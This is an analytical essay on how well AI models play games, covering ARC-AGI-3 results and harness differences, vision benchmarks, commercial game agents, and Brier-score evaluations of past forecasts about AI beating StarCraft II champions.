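Two seconds may also be optimistic. Models write their reasoning in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy. GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per question, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852. At 100 tokens a second, Astra would think for about two seconds and Neon for more than a minute and a half. The comparison is rough because companies count tokens differently.

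Many tests avoid this problem by pausing the game while the model thinks, or by using games in which nothing moves until the player does. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model makes good decisions. In StarCraft II, however, pausing would be a major caveat, because a professional who could stop the game before every command would also play much better.

Another option is to use a smaller, faster model. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent for the adventure game Genshin Impact that plans 200 milliseconds of play at a time, in six steps of 33 milliseconds. Each plan contains one mouse movement, plus up to four keys to hold down in each step. This is fast enough for most of an adventure game. But the agent can't change a plan partway through, so it will respond late to an attack that begins just after the plan starts.

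### What does ARC-AGI-3 test?

ARC-AGI-3 is the best test so far of how general-purpose models handle games they have never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests for AI, launched it in March 2026 with 25 public games and 110 private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square.

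Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by pressing things and seeing what changes. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and close copies of existing games, so a model can't rely on having read a guide. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person had a single attempt and received the same information as the models. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that someone has solved each one, though a typical person would not necessarily solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

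The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model uses *a*, its score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a maximum of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. It scores nothing for a level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%.

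This makes the scores easy to misread. A score of 70% could come from a model that was close to human level in every game, finishing all the levels but using about 20% more actions than the baseline. It could also come from a model that matched the baseline in 70% of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

At launch, the best score was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose very quickly:

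| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the company's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, reported the two November scores on the standard harness in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026). The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The harness was presumably the adapted one, since the model scored much lower on the standard one.

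The human comparison is most detailed for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for first-time players who completed the level, which is a higher standard than the typical first-time player because it excludes everyone who got stuck.

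The run that scored 99.9% was also much more expensive than human testers. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Why can the same model score 70% or 100%?

The two harnesses differ mainly in how much information the model retains between moves. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model receives the latest game state and any notes it saved, but not the private reasoning behind its earlier moves.

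OpenAI examined this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the model had to work out the game again after every action, because it was shown its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the history could hold at most about 42 pictures.

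The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between turns. When the history gets too long, the harness summarises the old material instead of deleting it. When OpenAI made the same two changes in its own test on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI sells the service that provides these features, so it had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness even when its reasoning setting was "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at the maximum setting. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 34 points is hard to explain as luck. Poor memory seems to have limited Astra's score far more than a lack of thinking time.

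Astra needed a special setup, but the setup seems fair for a comparison with humans. The human testers could remember what they had tried and why. A player who forgot every thought after every move would have a severe handicap, and the adapted harness mostly removes it.

Scores from the standard harness are still better for ranking models against each other, although adapted scores are better for comparing models with people. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended the standard harness as a way to compare different companies' models fairly. ARC Prize also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface.

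Other harnesses give models help that the human testers did not have:

| Harness | What it supplies | Did human testers have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Current state of the game, allowed actions, the model's own notes | Yes, and they remembered their reasoning too |
| Provider Adapter | Also past reasoning and a summary of earlier play | Yes, their ordinary memory |
| Coding harness | Also the ability to write and run programs | No |

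ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with a coding harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. The human testers couldn't run programs and didn't even have a scratchpad.

Programs are especially useful here because the score counts only actions in the game. A program that copies the game's rules can try thousands of routes without making a move in the game, and the model can then play the best one. People can also plan ahead in their heads, but on a far smaller scale.

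A harness can also contain its designers' ideas about how to win. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence, since success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones.

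Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official list. This is good evidence that Opus 5 can do much more with suitable software, but weaker evidence of how the model alone compares with a person.

Coding also helps small models. The company Tufa Labs used a small, freely available model to win a round of ARC Prize's 2026 contest that ended on 30 June. Its harness turned the state of each game into Python variables, and the model played by writing code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs also won the year's main ARC-AGI-3 competition, with a score of 72.56%.

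### Can the models see what they are playing?

OpenAI notes that in the official ARC-AGI-3 test, models receive the grid as text rather than as an image after each action, while people see coloured squares on a screen. ARC Prize will even test models that can't process images.

This could help or hurt the model compared with people. It receives the exact colour of every square, so it can't mistake dark blue for black, but it has to find shapes in thousands of symbols, whereas people can spot them at a glance. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how well the model would play from a screen. An ordinary high-definition screen has about two million pixels, roughly 500 times the number of squares in the grid, and a StarCraft II player has to pick out small soldiers who move, overlap and disappear behind each other. *VISTA* (2026) describes a harness that shows the model pictures of the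 25 public games instead of symbols.

Kelly and colleagues provide better evidence about how well models see. Their test has 544 questions, 316 of them with an image, in 136 groups of four similar versions. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. They also kept a group only if at least three of four people answered its original version correctly. Because the questions were chosen to expose models' weak points, the test would exaggerate how often models misread an ordinary picture.

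The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is how often a model would get all four versions in a group right, four times each. The top five averaged 85.8% on it.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter one. If its errors had been random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. So its errors were concentrated on particular questions, which it tended to get wrong every time. In a match, that could be worse than random slips, because an opponent who found a scene the agent always misread could keep recreating it. One team similarly found a way to beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row.

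Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Partly hidden objects were another common problem. Strategy games depend heavily on these visual skills. A player who scouts an enemy base, for example, needs to know how many soldiers are there and which way they are heading.

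More reasoning did little to improve a model's answers to vision questions. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort, using the stricter measure. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Pausing a game gives a model time to find a better plan, but if it has miscounted the enemy army, it may spend that time on a plan based on the wrong count.

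People had the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on the vision questions and lower accuracy on mathematics and logic. Compared with people, the models are therefore better suited to games made of exact symbols than to games with crowded screens.

### How well do they play commercial games?

Models have finished some commercial games from images alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also finished the game from screenshots.

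In FireRed, the player explores a large world, catches creatures and uses them in battles. Finishing the game takes many hours and requires remembering where to go next, so it is a good test of memory and persistence. It is a much weaker test of skill, since the opponents are computer-controlled, the battles wait for the player to choose a move, and many children have finished it. The models had also probably read many guides to the game during training, unlike a first-time player.

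Earlier Pokémon runs gave the model more help. *SIMA 2*, the paper on Google DeepMind's general-purpose game agent, contrasts its approach with David Hershey's 2025 Pokémon project, whose model received information about the underlying state of the game. Such information can include the character's exact position, which models often misjudge from an image, so two models that finish Pokémon may have achieved quite different things.

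OpenAI also mentions a demonstration by the researcher Ethan Mollick, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. The training data probably included material about the first Slay the Spire, which would have helped, but the model couldn't have memorised the cards or the best choices for that day. This game, too, waits for the player to act.

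Games that run in real time are harder. SIMA 2, which plays from video with a keyboard and mouse, runs on a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. DeepMind trained it mainly on recordings of people playing games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, then tested it on other games, including the Viking survival game ASKA.

SIMA 2 "substantially closes the gap with human performance", according to its developers, so people still did better overall. It was tested on tasks such as gathering wood, using menus and building simple objects. A new player may struggle with some of these, but they don't require expert skill.

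Other agents have had similar results. Lumine completed a five-hour storyline in Genshin Impact at about the speed of a human player. *Game-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an agent that also uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse. The agent played 3D browser games it had not trained on almost as well as people who were new to them.

These agents meet the conditions on screen input and controls better than AlphaStar did. But their developers did not have to match human limits on speed and aim, because they were not trying to show that the agents could outplay an expert.

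### How far are they from novices, skilled players and champions?

General-purpose models have passed novices in some kinds of game. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar puzzles in fewer actions than most successful first-time players. This is fairly close to the random-game task in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which required novice-level play after less than ten minutes. However, ARC-AGI-3 uses simple games and sets no limit on thinking time. In real-time 3D games, the best agents are closer to novices than to experts.

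How the models compare with skilled players is less clear. Nobody in the ARC-AGI-3 tests had practised the games, so the results can't show whether Astra would beat a person who had played one for a week. In the commercial games, the models didn't play against people. Many ordinary players also finish FireRed, and we don't know how a model that finishes it would do against a competitive Pokémon player.

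General-purpose models are far behind champions in real-time games. To catch up, a large model would have to react several times faster than it does now, read the screen more reliably and know the game much better. To meet Musk's challenge, xAI's Grok 5 would have to beat a champion team at League of Legends, but xAI was behind other companies even on games that wait for the player to move. Its Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games, in September.

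A general-purpose model might get around its slowness by letting a small, fast program control the mouse. Astra's programs for the maze game suggest that a model could write such a program itself. This might produce a very strong StarCraft II player, but the organisers of a match would have to limit the program's speed and accuracy, as they would for an agent like AlphaStar.

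## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Most forecasts of when an AI would beat the best StarCraft II players have been too early. The typical respondent in Korzekwa's 2019 survey expected that by early 2021 an agent would be clearly better than the best humans while playing from the screen at human speed. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave an easier version of the task a 90% chance of being feasible by mid-2026. Both dates have passed, and nobody has publicly shown an agent that can do either version.

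The typical forecast in Korzekwa's group was clearly wrong, because the question required a public result and none has appeared in almost eight years. The typical respondent expected one after two years. The two respondents who predicted much longer waits may still be right.

The researchers' forecasts are harder to score because AI Impacts asked when a leading lab could build the agent within a year, not when one would. The lack of a winning agent therefore doesn't prove the forecasts wrong.

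### How do the StarCraft forecasts score?

A Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. For one forecast, the penalty is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 50% forecast of something that didn't happen costs 0.5², or 0.25. A 90% forecast of the same event costs 0.9², or 0.81, so a confident mistake costs more than three times as much as a coin-flip guess.

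These are the penalties if only public results count:

| Forecast | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016: 50% | Mid-2021 | 0.25 |
| AI researchers, 2016: 90% | Mid-2026 | 0.81 |
| AI researchers, 2016, asked about ten years: 70% | Mid-2026 | 0.49 |
| Irpan, February 2019, with a speed cap: about 55% | February 2020 | 0.30 |
| Korzekwa's survey, 2019: two years | Early 2021 | No probability given |
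| Polymarket on Grok, August 2026: 3% | End of 2026 | 0.001 if Grok doesn't win |

The two penalties for mid-2026 are provisional. If the task became feasible in June 2026, a lab that started then would have until June 2027 to finish.

A 90% forecast can be reasonable and still get a penalty of 0.81, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts turn out wrong one time in ten. Polymarket's tiny penalty doesn't show much skill, since by August it was easy to see that Grok probably wouldn't play T1 this year.

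The players and fans who made predictions in 2016 gave no probabilities, but some of their claims are easy to check. Boxer said AI would never reach professional level and was proved wrong in less than three years. The fan who thought humans could keep winning until about 2030, if the AI had to play under restrictions, has so far been more accurate than most of the experts.

### How did the researchers do on other tasks?

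A single forecast is weak evidence of how good a group of forecasters is, but the 2016 survey covered 32 tasks. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged in February 2023 that AI had done 10 of them. The 10 did not include any of the tasks that involved playing a video game, which were StarCraft II, Angry Birds, the two Atari tasks and the random game. The surveyed researchers' overall Brier score was 0.21.

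Levermore counted a task as feasible only if an AI had publicly done it. To allow for the year a lab would need to do a task, he compared the results in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with the forecasts for five and a half years. He also rounded the forecasts down, except that those below 10% counted as 10%. For example, StarCraft II was forecast to have a 50% chance of being feasible within five years and a 90% chance within ten, so he counted it as 50%.

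Levermore's table of forecasts and verdicts shows where the 0.21 comes from:

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing the total of 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. More than 70% of the total comes from six tasks that AI did after the researchers gave it only a 10% chance, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. Most of the researchers' error came from underestimating AI on language, images and code, while their misses on games came from overestimating it.

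Levermore at first counted StarCraft II as done. He changed his mind after a commenter pointed out that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. He also changed his verdict on whether AI could explain its moves in a computer game, from no to yes. After these changes, the score got worse, rising from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft II change had no effect, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The whole increase came from the verdict on explaining moves, because a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

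The researchers' score beats the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, and Levermore thought they had done fairly well. But 0.25 is easy to beat when most of the tasks remain undone. After rounding, the researchers' average forecast was 21%. Someone who had given that figure for every task would have scored 0.22, so knowing which tasks were easier seems to have helped the researchers very little.

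### Does a task count if nobody has done it?

Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, disagreed with Levermore about one of the Atari tasks, which was to beat professional testers at every game. Grace judged in 2020, after DeepMind announced Agent57, that the task was more likely than not feasible. In 2023, Levermore marked it as not done.

Agent57 had beaten the human baseline in 57 Atari games, and for at least 49 of them the baseline came from professional testers. But there are hundreds of Atari games. Levermore wanted a public result covering all of them, which Agent57 did not provide. Grace asked the survey's own question, whether a lab could beat the baseline in the rest within a year.

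Her case rests on how researchers had chosen the 57 games. They drew 50 of them at random from 123 that met some basic conditions, such as having a single-player mode. If six or more of the 123 had been too hard for Agent57, a random draw of 50 would have missed all of them only about 4% of the time. So the agent could probably have learned nearly all of the 123. But, as Grace recognised, researchers had been developing their methods on the chosen games for about eight years, and the methods may suit those games better than the rest.

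Grace's verdict seems closer to the survey question. Using it would worsen the researchers' overall score from 0.21 to 0.24, because their forecast for this task counts as 10% in Levermore's scoring.

The same reasoning could also support the StarCraft forecast. The 2016 question set no speed limit, so a lab could let an agent like AlphaStar act at any speed, and add a second network to convert the screen image into the lists of units that AlphaStar takes as input. The screen shows only part of the map, so the agent would still have to learn where to look, and it would have to beat players better than MaNa. In mid-2021 it was hard to say whether a lab could have done this in a year.

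The task was probably feasible by mid-2026. Sony's Gran Turismo agent drove almost as fast with a small picture in place of track data, and several companies had agents that played from video with a mouse and keyboard. If the task was feasible by then, the researchers' 90% forecast was right and its squared error is 0.01 instead of 0.81. Nobody can settle this without building the agent, which is a serious problem with asking what is feasible.

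### Do researchers give the same wait whenever someone asks?

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), was also impressed by the 2016 forecasts at first. By his count, the researchers were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and Angry Birds was the only task they missed after giving it a 90% chance. He changed his mind when he compared their answers with the 2022 survey.

He suspected that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, and would choose the same number whenever they were asked. The idea comes from the writer Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts always seemed to put human-level AI about 30 years away. If researchers forecast this way, every predicted date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, instead of staying the same.

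The median task moved three years, halfway between the two. Most of the games moved further:

| Task | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2022 | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |
| New Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
| StarCraft II from the screen | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |
| Half of Atari games, quickly | 2021 | 2027 | 6 |
| Random computer game | 2026 | 2032 | 6 |
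| Go with human practice | 2024.5 | 2032 | 7.5 |

The StarCraft forecast slipped by four years over a six-year period. Alexander's table overstates the slip as five years because it lists the 2016 forecast as 2020, but the median that year was five years, which leads to 2021. Over the same period, the expected wait fell from five years to about three.

Some of the slip was also reasonable. A researcher in 2016 might have given a task a 10% chance of being feasible within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten. If the task still wasn't feasible after six years, the early dates would be ruled out, and a smooth curve through those answers would then reach an even chance in the second half of 2024. A consistent forecaster would therefore have moved the date by about three years, so at most about a year of the StarCraft slip needs another explanation.

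Alexander's theory works much better for the random game. In 2016, researchers predicted it would take ten years. In 2022 they again predicted ten years, although their earlier forecast implied that less than five remained.

The best evidence for his theory comes from tasks that AI had already done. A poker program beat elite professionals in 2019, yet researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to have an even chance of winning the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended and, according to the judges Alexander relied on, completed five more tasks that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. People who made these mistakes probably didn't have a detailed picture of what a StarCraft agent would need.

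Alexander's verdicts are not fully independent of Levermore's, because the two discussed them and each changed some of his own.

### Why has nobody built the agent?

One possible reason is that winning on human terms is harder than people thought. The best evidence comes from 2019, when DeepMind was still working on the problem. Under Irpan's forecast, AlphaStar could read the game's data and fight about twice as fast as a professional, yet DeepMind still fell well short of beating every professional within the year. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain that miss, because the lab had plenty of money, Blizzard's help and an agent that had already won ten games in a row.

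More recent results also suggest that the game is hard, at least for general-purpose models. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* (2026), models played the original StarCraft, with its Brood War expansion, against each other in real time. None got beyond beginner level in 171 matches. Older models tended to treat it as a turn-based game, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. OpenAI's Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest reasoning setting, averaging 12.6 actions per minute (APM), while even a slow human player manages about 30.

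A model can avoid this slowness by writing a program that plays for it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write one for Brood War. The best programs, written by GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. But people spent far longer than an hour on the winning programs, and the survey allowed a lab a year. Neither test is strong evidence of how well an agent that a lab trained specifically for StarCraft II would play.

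Another explanation is that labs lost interest. DeepMind stopped after the 2019 paper, and there is no public record of a leading lab trying and failing to win from the screen since then. According to Korzekwa, people could probably write programs that beat new StarCraft players as early as 1998, but no AI beat a strong professional until AlphaStar did in 2018. DeepMind reached that level in less than three years, which suggests that progress depends a lot on whether a lab is interested.

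Meanwhile, language models have put mathematics ahead of games, reversing the order researchers expected. In 2016 the typical researcher expected AI to beat the best StarCraft II players about 45 years before it could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI was proving dozens of new theorems by mid-2026. Its author had not expected a paper in a top journal that year.

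This fits the idea that labs put their effort elsewhere, but it would also fit if mathematics suits language models better than games do. Angry Birds is a better test because it suits reinforcement learning well. The game is slow and has no opponent, and a program can easily score each shot. Researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best players by mid-2022, but it still hadn't when Levermore and Alexander checked in 2023. Levermore thought the main reason was that no lab had seriously tried. Smaller teams had entered competitions for years without success, so the game can't be trivial. But if even Angry Birds went unsolved for lack of interest, the missed date for StarCraft II is weak evidence that a lab would fail at that game if it tried seriously.

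Labs may also have had no good reason to remove the last few caveats. In 2019 DeepMind responded to complaints by giving AlphaStar a camera and a tighter speed limit, but never replaced its lists of units with a picture. Doing so would have made training much more expensive, and it had already earned DeepMind a major paper and a lot of publicity.

That incentive has started to change, because companies now want agents that can use any computer program the way an office worker does. On 2 December 2026, SpaceX and Tesla streamed an agent called Groktimus playing Diablo IV, an action game about killing monsters, with three human teammates. *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026) reports that the agent receives only video of the screen and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. A small, fast network watches the last five seconds of video and controls the character while a larger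 Grok model plans, which is one way around the slowness of large models.

The agent grew out of a project called Digital Optimus, which *Musk's Macrohard Project Arises Amid Growing Legal Scrutiny* describes as an attempt to reproduce the work of entire software companies. The companies behind the agent used games to show that it could use a computer in real time, but they didn't build it to win at games.

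The stream is weak evidence of skill, since Diablo's monsters are computer-controlled and the team was playing on Hard, which many ordinary players can manage. Some viewers also suspected that a person briefly took over, and the on-screen display of key presses couldn't rule that out. Still, the stream suggests that commercial work may remove two of the oldest caveats, that agents read game data and issue direct commands, even if nobody sets out to build a fair StarCraft player. But commercial work gives companies no reason to limit an agent to human speed and accuracy, because a customer who wants a spreadsheet filled in would rather have it done faster.

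Difficulty seems to explain most of the misses in 2019 and perhaps early 2020, when DeepMind was still trying or had only just stopped. Lack of effort better explains the misses since then. The respondents who said "two years" in early 2019 probably underestimated the work and also wrongly assumed that somebody would keep doing it.

### Can AI learn a random game in ten minutes?

Another 2016 forecast whose date fell in 2026 was for the random-game task, in which an agent has to match a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. The median researcher who supplied the dates gave the task a 50% chance of being achieved by mid-2026.

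On balance, AI has not yet publicly done this, but it is much closer to doing so than to beating StarCraft champions when playing from the screen. GPT-6 Astra already learns unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most successful first-time players. But it had no time limit, and a random selection from all computer games would include many that don't wait for the player. A model that takes five seconds per reply can respond only 120 times in ten minutes. Companies have built faster agents for real-time games, but these are still slightly worse than new players, even in fairly simple 3D games.

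Swerdlow's result is less damaging here than it sounds. A person who has played StarCraft for nine minutes is also a beginner and may not have worked out how to build an army, so the models might well beat that person. However, the models played only each other, and they had probably been trained on a lot of text about the game.

A proper test would give one fixed agent and a group of new players nine minutes with each of perhaps 50 games, drawn at random from a large online store. Nobody has published such a test. Under the survey's definition, a lab that started in June 2026 would have until June 2027 to pass it, and one of the leading labs probably could.

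Half of the researchers gave the date by which they saw a 50% chance that the task would be feasible. Their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the task is judged feasible (lower scores are better). AI Impacts asked the other half for the chance within ten years, and their median answer was 25%. That forecast scores 0.06 if the task isn't feasible and 0.56 if it is. The 2022 respondents, who moved the 50% date to 2032, were probably too cautious.
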